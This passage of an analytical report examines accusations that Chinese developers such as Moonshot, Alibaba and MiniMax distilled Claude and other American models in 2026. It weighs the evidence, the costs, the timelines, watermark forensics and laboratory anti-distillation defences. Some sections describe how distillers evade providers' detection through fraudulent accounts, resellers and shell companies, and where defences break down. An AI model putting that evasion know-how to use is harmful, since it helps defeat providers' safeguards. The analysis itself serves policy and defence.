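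Barry ranked GLM 5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking, so the alleged campaign could be a case of dangerous capability passing from closed models into public weights. Anthropic does not say how large the hacking campaign was or what GLM 5.3 gained from it. Most of the exchanges it attributes to Zhipu were instead meant to clean up reasoning traces Zhipu had already collected. Zhipu might also have made substantial progress on its hacking challenges without a teacher model, because a program can check whether an attack on a practice target worked, which makes hacking, like mathematics, well suited to reinforcement learning.

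Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation helped student models reach dangerous biology and hacking capabilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. It gives no figures, but the claim is consistent with what Kaunismaa and colleagues found when they trained models on harmless answers.

### The accusation about Kimi K3

The White House accused China in general terms on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, said that "industrial-scale" campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according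 to TechRadar. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. On 22 July, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that he also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation and had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. He published no evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote the same day that sanctions would be "on the table", according to PC Watch, a Japanese technology site.

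Moonshot denied the claim and credited its own innovations. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a more specific objection from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. He wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model in 15 days.

This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mostly from Fable's answers, but a weaker one against the claim that Moonshot used Fable at all. Freifeld reports that Anthropic disabled access to Fable worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, more than a month before K3's release, so some customers evidently had it earlier. Moonshot also wouldn't have needed Fable from the start. Pretraining a model as large as K3 takes much longer than two weeks, but fine-tuning on a teacher's traces can happen near the end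 and can be quick.

Anthropic's September report only partly supports Kratsios's accusation. The company attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, a period that includes the weeks before K3's release. But it says the great majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older line of models, and its account of Moonshot doesn't mention Fable. Anthropic writes that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. The government may have had information from another source. Until it publishes such information, the claim that Moonshot distilled Claude is much better supported than the claim that it distilled Fable for K3.

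China's Ministry of Commerce replied in a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. Like Xian, it pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard. CSET observes that the ministry flatly rejects the accusation while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. These positions are consistent, but the claim that distillation is widespread is not evidence about how Moonshot trained K3.

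Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, though they made no firm commitment, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a republished Reuters article.

### The September advisory

The American government's fullest account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, a Chinese developer that Anthropic had not named, of distillation. They say that StepFun used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4 model between late 2025 and early 2026,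 and that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also repeat the claim that Moonshot used Fable to train K3, again without providing the underlying data.

The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that the agencies hedge this claim of awareness and don't claim that Beijing directed the campaigns. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

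Some details in the advisory are questionable. The agencies include Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later updates of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have used without an account. These problems suggest that the agencies didn't separate permitted from unauthorised use when compiling the lists, and that readers shouldn't rely on any single entry, but they don't show that the main accusations are false.

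The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but this evidence, like Anthropic's counts, doesn't measure what the models gained.

### How providers attribute traffic

A provider that suspects distillation has to work out which accounts belong together and who is behind them. To link accounts, it looks for patterns across many of them. A single request for a careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts stand out. To find out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic says it used network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same people. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public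 profiles of the company's senior staff.

Resold access makes it harder to attribute requests to a particular company. Because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, many people there buy it through resellers, often called transfer stations, which pass requests along under their own accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some of Alibaba's requests came through accounts that also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that attributes all of a reseller's traffic to one company will count other people's requests, but it will miss some of the company's requests if it counts only those it can firmly tie to that company. SCSP also points out that using a relay doesn't prove that a particular customer is distilling.

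A company can also obtain Claude's answers without querying Claude itself. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them, and Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts for training. Those conversations would appear in Anthropic's logs as the activity of many unconnected users. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect conversations. That suspicion is reasonable, but a reseller can also exist to make money, and this one may offer only those models because customers want them.

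Even correctly identifying who sent the requests doesn't establish what they were for. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure and research new model designs. NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software. Such help may be valuable to a rival developer, but it is distillation only if the outputs are used for training. A provider's logs usually don't record what happens to an answer after it leaves the provider's servers. SenseTime may be an exception, because it reportedly had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic would have seen part of the training process.

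### Interests on both sides

Anthropic sells access to models that compete with free Chinese ones. It also supports export controls on advanced chips and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that leaders of American laboratories would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the accusations are a sign of American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models.

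The accused companies, like their accusers, had interests at stake when they denied the claims or stayed silent. When Kratsios made his claim, Moonshot was trying to close a funding round that valued it at up to $50 billion, and sanctions could have kept American investors away. Alibaba was contesting its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies when Anthropic's letter became public.

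OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation in February, which makes it less likely that one company invented or misread the problem. But their findings aren't fully independent, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories. None of the accusers has published the records behind its claims. They have legitimate reasons to withhold them, since the records contain customers' data and could help distillers avoid detection. An outside auditor could still inspect the records in confidence and report whether they support the attributions.

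### Evidence from Chinese papers and patents

Researchers often describe their training data in published documents, which can establish that a student model was trained on an American model's outputs. A provider's logs usually can't establish this. Reuters has published two reviews of such documents.

The first appeared at the end of July 2026. AsiaOne republished a version as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), and MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, republished another. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents with military or security links. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases.

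In one case, researchers in a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit wanted a model that could handle sensitive source code. They used GPT-3.5 to summarise code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that classifies text for social media monitoring.

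These are small, specialised systems, much narrower than a general model like Kimi K3. Some of the cases may not involve outputs from American models. Reuters describes a military university that used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and an academy that did something similar for target recognition at sea. As reported, both are ordinary compression, with no American teacher model mentioned. The number of documents therefore overstates how many military projects Reuters showed to depend on American models.

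For the second review, which AsiaOne republished on 17 November, Reuters examined more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These examples come closer to the leading open-weight developers:

- **Shanghai Jiao Tong University, November 2024.** Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
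- **Alibaba, April 2025.** The company's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
- **Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan, February 2026.** Researchers had GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems, and trained a smaller model on the plans.

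The Alibaba paper is the most revealing because in it a company that Anthropic accuses describes training its own models on an American competitor's outputs. But those outputs came from OpenAI's models, not Claude, and the paper predates the campaign described in Anthropic's letter by a year. The paper doesn't establish a breach by itself, because OpenAI allows exceptions to its restrictions on using outputs to develop competing models, and Reuters doesn't report what terms applied to Alibaba. None of the three projects involved training a flagship model. A company has little reason to publish a paper about training its flagship model on a competitor's outputs, especially if doing so broke the provider's terms, so the lack of such papers isn't evidence that it didn't happen.

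Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to deploy in manufacturing. The documents don't instruct companies to distil American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

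### Distillation outside China

Distillation is also common outside China, according to the Reuters article that AsiaOne republished. The Chinese ministry said American companies had distilled Chinese models, but did not name any of them. In a documented case of a different kind, the American company Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, acknowledged in March 2026 that its Composer 2 agent ran on top of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, according to Fortune (2026). Cursor built on Kimi's weights rather than training a separate model on Kimi's answers. It didn't need disguised accounts because Moonshot had published the weights for anyone to download.

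## Indirect evidence on how far distillation explains open models' progress

Unauthorised distillation probably helped several Chinese developers improve their models sooner and more cheaply, mainly in the later stages of training. How much sooner is unknown. The public evidence doesn't support claims that distillation explains most of their progress or that it explains almost none.

The delay that matters for open-weight safeguards is how many months later a model as good as Kimi K3 would have appeared if its developer had never used a closed model's outputs. Nobody can observe this delay directly, so estimates rely on the amount of text collected, release dates, benchmark trends and traces of the closed model in the open model's writing.

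### Tokens and dollars

Providers count exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens, and converting exchanges to tokens requires an average length per exchange, which Anthropic has not published. A short answer with some reasoning might take 2,000 tokens, and a long coding session far more. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026). On that assumption, Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens.

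The table applies a low and a high assumption to Anthropic's counts and uses a price of $50 per million for every token. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) gives this as the launch price for Claude Fable 5's output.

| Campaign | Exchanges | At 2,000 tokens each | At 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, announced February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.3 billion, $15,000 | 3.8 billion, $190,000 |
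| MiniMax, announced February 2026 | 13 million | 26 billion, $1.3 million | 325 billion, $16 million |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 23 million | 46 billion, $2.3 million | 575 billion, $29 million |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 302 billion, $15 million | 3.8 trillion, $189 million |

The dollar figures are rough. Fable did not exist during the earlier campaigns, and distillers using resellers or subscriptions may have paid much less than list price. Long agent sessions are also mostly input, such as files and tool results, which costs $10 per million tokens. If nine-tenths of each 25,000-token exchange was input, the costs in the last column fall by 72%. The text would also be less useful for distillation, since a student model learns little about Claude from tokens that Claude did not write.

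These amounts are small compared with pretraining. Moonshot pretrained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). MiniMax's exchanges would come to 0.2% to 2% of that. Only Alibaba's would reach a substantial fraction, 24%, and only on the high assumption.

The amounts of text collected are large compared with fine-tuning datasets. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and the set DeepSeek used to distill R1 into student models had 4.3 billion. Even at 2,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax could have filled the Olmo 3 set with Claude's answers and had some left over. Lambert thinks a set ten times as large would be reasonable, and that the text Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

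The costs would not deter a large company. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to the House Select Committee on China, and even the highest estimate for Alibaba is under 0.4% of that. Distillation is not always the cheaper route, since the $1.3 million for MiniMax is more than four times what DeepSeek says it spent on the reinforcement learning and other training behind R1 and R1-Zero. But Chinese developers are often shorter of chips than of money, and buying Claude's answers lets them use someone else's chips. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute.

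The conversion still doesn't measure how much a student model benefits. Developers use many outputs to clean or sort existing data, which can take many tokens to produce a few good training examples. Lambert notes that a strong teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse. However, in *s1*, training on 1,000 examples produced large gains. The totals make it implausible that most of these campaigns replaced pretraining, but quite plausible that they supplied much of the fine-tuning data.

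### Could Moonshot have trained Kimi K3 on Fable?

The White House's claim that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3 can be checked against the two models' timelines. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates for Fable. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* and K3's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), give the dates for K3.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
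|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends it for all customers after a government order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the technical report |

Customers could therefore use Fable for about 18 of the 37 days before K3's launch. Before 9 June, only Anthropic and outside testers, including the American government and UK AISI, had access, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

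Anthropic counted an average of 250,000 Moonshot exchanges a day over the summer. At that rate, the three days in June would have produced 750,000 exchanges, and all 18 days 4.5 million. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts the usual size of a fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. But Anthropic says most of the requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus models, so the number of exchanges with Fable was probably much smaller.

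The harder problem for Moonshot would have been using the data in time. Lambert describes a long process that starts with fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, after which the developer has the new model write further examples, filters them, and runs extensive reinforcement learning. K3's process was especially elaborate. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary by genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine teacher models of its own, covering general requests, agent work and coding at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one model. Moonshot could hardly have put Fable's July answers through all of that by July 16, but it might have used answers from June in a late round of fine-tuning.

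Fable could also have graded K3's attempts during reinforcement learning, though Lambert doubts this, partly because of the cost. The commentary says that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated environments in which a model practises, across training and evaluation. If Fable had graded one attempt in each, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500 each time, it would have cost $11.5 million at launch prices. A company seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion might pay that, but the grading would also have taken more than twice as many exchanges as Anthropic attributes to Moonshot from May to July. Any grading by Fable was therefore probably on a much smaller scale.

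Lambert concludes that Fable likely had no impact on K3 as a teacher. The dates support a slightly weaker conclusion, that Fable could not have supplied a large part of K3's ability but might have contributed something late in its development. Kratsios's accusation could then be true even if Fable accounts for little of what K3 can do. The timing is also not evidence against distillation from older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for months.

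### The gap over time

If Chinese models are catching up with American ones mainly because of distillation, the gap might shrink when distillation increases. SCSP charts the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points.

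The American frontier rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, the last three gaps correspond to lags of roughly two, seven and four months. The four-month estimate for K3 fits Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, in which Lambert judges that the lag had fallen to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine.

The trend doesn't clearly follow what is known about distillation. The largest fall in the gap ended with R1, whose mathematical ability came mostly from reinforcement learning. The gap then widened during 2025, although American agencies say that DeepSeek was distilling American models until the middle of that year. It narrowed again by July 2026, after Anthropic had reported much larger campaigns. Distillation could still matter a great deal if the gap would have widened further in 2025 without it. The chart can't rule this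 out, because it includes no Chinese developer known to have gone without American outputs.

SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation and that benchmarks cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. Chip supply and the time American companies took to release finished models also changed over the same period. Benchmark scores may make the gap look smaller than it is. Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models, as quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

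One would expect a steady lag of a few months whether a developer trains on the outputs of each new American model or copies ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that OpenAI and Google, which have a great deal of computing power, developed many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models. Companies with less computing power can replicate such innovations once they know the innovations work, and no change to a provider's outputs would prevent this.

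### Finding the teacher in the student

Forensic methods look for signs in a finished model that it was distilled from a particular teacher. According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said in July 2026 that the government was "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. It is unclear from the remark whether he meant true watermarks or looser signs, such as a model calling itself Claude.

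A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in its model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and the model picks green ones slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens, *G*, in a text of *n* tokens and calculate

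*z* = (*G* − γ*n*) / √(*n*γ(1 − γ))

where γ is the proportion of the vocabulary that is green. Ordinary text should give a *z* near zero. If the investigator treats anything above 4 as a match, chance alone produces a false match about 3 times in 100,000.

*On the Learnability of Watermarks* (2023) showed that a student trained on watermarked text can learn to produce the watermark. The student's version may be faint. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the student picks green tokens 28% of the time instead of 25%. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the expected *z* is 2.2, and the test detects the student about 4% of the time. In 10,000 tokens, the expected *z* is 6.9 and the detection rate is 99.8%, with the same theoretical rate of false matches. Larger samples are easy to get when the suspected student is an open-weight model, because an investigator can download it and generate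 as much text as the test needs.

False matches would be more common in practice than the formula implies. It treats each token as independent, but real models repeat phrases and favour certain words, some of which will happen to be green. With a very large sample, even a slight preference for green tokens could push *z* above 4. An investigator should therefore repeat the test with wrong keys and on models that cannot have learned from the teacher. Missed matches are also likely, since further training may gradually remove the watermark.

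Even a genuine watermark match wouldn't show how the student got the text, since a teacher's answers also circulate through resellers, the web and other students' outputs. *On the Learnability of Watermarks* warns against using watermarks to blame a specific model, because someone else can train a model to imitate the pattern. The strength of the match also doesn't measure capability, since a student could pick up the watermark from a million trivial answers.

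If a teacher model's outputs carry no watermark, the only traces they leave in a student model are resemblances in style, errors or word probabilities. According to Lambert, some Chinese models call themselves Claude because fine-tuning teaches a model clusters of tokens that often occur together in its examples. But a method that ranks possible teachers by resemblance will always rank one first, even if the real teacher is not on the list. Measuring the method's false-positive rate requires testing it on models whose training data is known, and few developers of leading models publish their training data.

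### Why distillation might matter more than its volume suggests

Anthropic argues that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. The size and persistence of the alleged campaigns offer some support for this, because the companies presumably thought the outputs were worth the effort. The evidence is weaker for a company as rich as Alibaba, which could rationally pay for a small improvement.

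A stronger argument concerns skills that a model can barely perform. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail in DeepSeek's form of reinforcement learning, they receive the same score, and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

If *p* is 0.1%, the student has a success to learn from on only 1.6% of problems. If a small set of a teacher's solutions raises *p* to 5%, it has one on 56% of problems, 35 times as many. The student would then make most of its gains through its own reinforcement learning, but without the teacher those gains might have started much later.

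Lambert gives the physics benchmark CritPt, on which American laboratories are far ahead, as an example of where this could matter. He also thought in February that Claude was an unusually valuable teacher model for agent work, because no other model quite matched it. Much of the alleged collection by Moonshot and MiniMax had targeted agent work.

Asking what percentage of a model's progress came from distillation is misleading when distillation and reinforcement learning produce a larger gain together than the sum of their separate gains. If a model gains 2 points from a teacher's examples alone, 5 from reinforcement learning alone and 20 from both, 13 of the 20 points come from the combination and can't be assigned to either method. The developer could credit reinforcement learning while the teacher's provider said that its outputs made the result possible, and both would be telling the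 truth.

### Reinforcement learning, engineering and talent

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a model builder at the AI company Zyphra, disputes the importance of this head start, arguing that getting a few initial successes is rarely the bottleneck. A developer can sample many answers from its own model, keep the good ones, fine-tune on them and repeat, which works but wastes some computing. The harder problems, which a developer has to solve itself, are building varied practice tasks, scoring answers reliably and stopping the model from exploiting flaws in the scoring. Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs, so the writer has practical experience of distillation as well as an interest in its reputation.

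Chinese companies could also replace the outputs with work by human experts. American laboratories pay experts in fields such as mathematics and medicine to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and the same essay argues that China has plenty of people who could do this. Using a model is cheaper and easier. The best open-weight models are another substitute. Lambert says that developers of fully open models have found it hard to improve their results by switching to the strongest teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model. If so, losing access to Claude would set a developer back less than Claude's lead on benchmarks suggests.

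K3 provides evidence of sources of progress other than distillation. It activates 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion in K2. If Moonshot trained both on the same number of tokens, K3 used about 3.25 times as much compute. Moonshot also reports that K3's training was 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into capability. Together, these gains would give K3 about eight times K2's effective compute, which would produce a much better model without training on Claude's outputs. However, Moonshot attributes the efficiency gain partly to "refined training and data recipes", so the figure combines gains from architecture and data, and the better data could include other models' outputs.

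Lambert concludes that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". This is his judgement, not a measurement. He knows how such models are built and has visited Moonshot, but he also favours open models.

Chan told Congress that the distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He pointed to published advances in efficiency, including DeepSeek's sparse attention and Moonshot's hybrid attention, and to the large number of Chinese researchers at leading conferences. He also listed smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad among the likely causes. The published research shows that these companies can innovate, but not how much their innovations contributed to a particular model. Fedasiuk expects that ending distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. His estimate carries some weight because he wants Washington to be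 ready to sanction companies that extract outputs by fraud, and a larger effect would have helped his case.

On balance, distillation seems to have sped up these models' development without being the main source of their abilities. It probably matters most to developers that are entering a new field or have few chips and little data of their own. Its importance may also be falling. Lambert argues that fine-tuning's share of a model's final performance has shrunk since developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and that it will keep shrinking.

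### What would settle the question

A developer's training records would allow the most direct test. Investigators would need the fine-tuning data with the source of each example, the logs of any outside model used for grading, and a copy of the model from before those outputs entered training. They could then repeat the later training in three ways:

- with all the data the developer used;
- without any outputs from closed American models;
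- with replacements the developer could have obtained at similar cost, such as its own model's best answers or work by paid experts.

Comparing the first two runs would show what the outputs contributed to that model. Comparing the first and third would show what the developer would lose if providers cut off its access, which is more useful for policy. Investigators should also measure hacking and other dangerous skills separately, because a small effect on average scores could hide a large effect on those skills. The test would be far more expensive if the outputs had entered pretraining.

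No accused company has an obvious reason to open its records, so a natural experiment is more likely. Fable's suspension in June was a poor one. It lasted 19 days, applied to every customer, and left Anthropic's other models available. A better case would be a provider suddenly cutting off one developer while similar developers kept their access. The estimated effect would be

(change in the cut-off developer's score) − (change in the others' average score)

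If the cut-off developer gained 4 index points over the next six months and the others gained 9, the estimated loss would be 5 points. This estimate is valid only if the developers would otherwise have progressed at the same rate and the cut-off developer did not regain access, for example through another provider or a reseller.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a permanent loss of access would be a "temporary setback" for some laboratories. It expects independent laboratories to suffer most and large technology companies to suffer less, because they have more data of their own. If so, Moonshot should fall behind Alibaba for a time, especially in the skills for which it had relied on Claude. If both companies kept improving as before, and Claude's answers had really stopped reaching them, distillation would have mattered little.

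## Laboratory tests of outputs that are harder to learn from

In laboratory tests, researchers have altered a teacher model's answers so that small student models learned much less from them. In one case, the students lost more than four-fifths of their accuracy. Most of these tests used school mathematics and a distiller who trained on the answers as received. When other researchers let the distiller clean the data, ask more questions or continue with reinforcement learning, much of the protection often disappeared.

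### What counts as success

An anti-distillation method alters a model's answers so that a student learns less from them, while customers can still use them. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, define success by two conditions:

accuracy(student trained on original answers) − accuracy(student trained on altered answers) > δ

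accuracy(teacher) − accuracy(teacher with altered answers) ≤ ε

δ is the smallest loss the provider wants to inflict on the student, and ε is the largest loss it will accept for its own model, the teacher. Suppose δ is 20 percentage points and ε is 2. A method that lowers the student from 60% to 35% and the teacher from 90% to 89% meets both conditions. A method that lowers the student to 30% but the teacher to 75% fails, because the model that customers use drops 15 points.

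The definition counts only final answers, so a teacher could meet it with correct answers and unreadable explanations. It also doesn't account for how well the student would have done without the teacher. If a student would score 50% without distillation and 60% with it, a protection can lower the student's score by at most 10 points, because a sensible distiller will discard answers that make the student worse.

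### Choosing words that mislead a student

The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. A provider doesn't know which student will train on its answers, so it uses a small open model as a stand-in, or proxy. It first works out which small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase the proxy's error on a chosen task, and makes a second copy with that change. For every possible next token, it then calculates

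Δ(token) = [log *p*(token, worse copy) − log *p*(token, proxy)] / *s*

where *s* is the size of the change. A positive Δ means that the worse copy favours the token more than the proxy does, so training on that token should push a student towards the worse copy. The teacher picks its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*(token, teacher)/*T* + λ · Δ(token))

where *T* is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, and λΔ is −0.5, +0.5 and 0. The new probabilities are about 38%, 52% and 10%. The teacher now prefers its second choice, which is still a reasonable word but a worse one to learn from.

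Savani and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 as their teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. They tested the models on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. For comparison, they also made the teacher's answers worse by raising the sampling temperature. This made distillation useless to the student only once the teacher's own accuracy had fallen to 20%, whereas the teacher could still score 70% with antidistillation sampling.

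In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues put the trade-off at a student loss of about 40% for a teacher loss of 20%. This is a clear improvement over random damage, but the teacher's loss is far above any small ε. Few customers would keep paying for a model that was a fifth less accurate.

### Rewriting the reasoning trace

Ma and colleagues had a second model rewrite each trace before the user saw it, without changing the teacher. In the simplest version, they told this model to make the trace unhelpful for distillation and keep the final answer. They found a better instruction through an automated search, in which another model proposed instructions and the researchers scored each one by how much it harmed the performance of three small proxy students. The highest-scoring instruction asked for esoteric, densely technical language.

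With the same 7-billion-parameter teacher and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the rewriter, three students lost most of their accuracy on GSM8K. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 30.1% to 5.9%, Llama-3.2-3B from 57.7% to 8.6%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 74.9% to 13.6%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the method harms stronger students more because they learn the corrupted reasoning better. The stronger students did lose more percentage points, but each student lost between 80% and 85% of its original accuracy, so the larger drops mainly reflect higher starting accuracy.

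The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH because the much larger rewriter corrected its mistakes. A provider protecting its best model would have no stronger model to correct its mistakes, so the tests in which the rewriter was no larger than the teacher are more relevant. The table gives GSM8K accuracy with Llama-3.2-3B as the student.

| Teacher's parameters | Rewriter's parameters | Teacher, before and after | Student, original and rewritten traces |
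|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 120 billion | 88.8%, 91.6% | 57.7%, 8.6% |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 88.8%, 89.3% | 57.7%, 23.6% |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 88.8%, 88.1% | 57.7%, 30.2% |
| 120 billion | 120 billion | 93.5%, 93.3% | 54.5%, 19.9% |

Even when the student and teacher were the same size, the student lost 27 to 35 points and the teacher lost less than one. By the two conditions above, this is the strongest published result. However, the provider has to generate every trace twice, and the user has to wait for the first version to finish before the rewriting starts.

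Difficult vocabulary may not explain the whole effect. When the researchers told the teacher model to use it in its reasoning from the start, students trained on the resulting traces stayed within 3 points of normal.

### Removing information from the probabilities

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, try to remove the extra information that a student gets from a teacher's token probabilities. If *X* is the text so far, *Y* the correct next token and *Z* the teacher's scores for all tokens, they want to reduce

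*I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) − *I*(*Z*; *Y*)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information the scores contain about the text beyond what the correct next token provides. That extra information includes what a student model can learn from the probabilities of the other tokens.

Their method multiplies the scores by a matrix before the user receives them. They train the matrix to keep the correct token's score high and to make a proxy student's parameter updates point in a very different direction from those the original scores would cause. They prove that no such matrix can increase the conditional mutual information. But an invertible matrix does not reduce it either, so the protection has to come from how the matrix is trained. They report much weaker distillation and little loss of task accuracy in tests with Llama 3 and other models, on three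 datasets and against four distillation algorithms.

In the ideal case, the scores would identify only the correct token. A student would then learn about as much from them as it does from text, which can be a lot, as the models distilled from R1 show. The method therefore matters only where a provider exposes its model's probabilities, which commercial APIs usually hide.

### Giving many accounts the same randomness

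Diao and colleagues designed lossless anti-distillation sampling to counter distillers who spread requests over many accounts. A language model's answer depends on the request and on random numbers, which the provider's software normally generates anew for each answer. With this method, the software instead derives the numbers from the subject of the request and how many times that account has asked about the subject before. If 50 accounts each ask the same question for the first time, they all get the same answer. A single account gets different random numbers each time it asks about a subject, so its owner sees the usual variety of answers.

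For *K* accounts with *T* requests each, the upper bound on the gap between a student's error on the collected answers and its error on new ones changes as follows:

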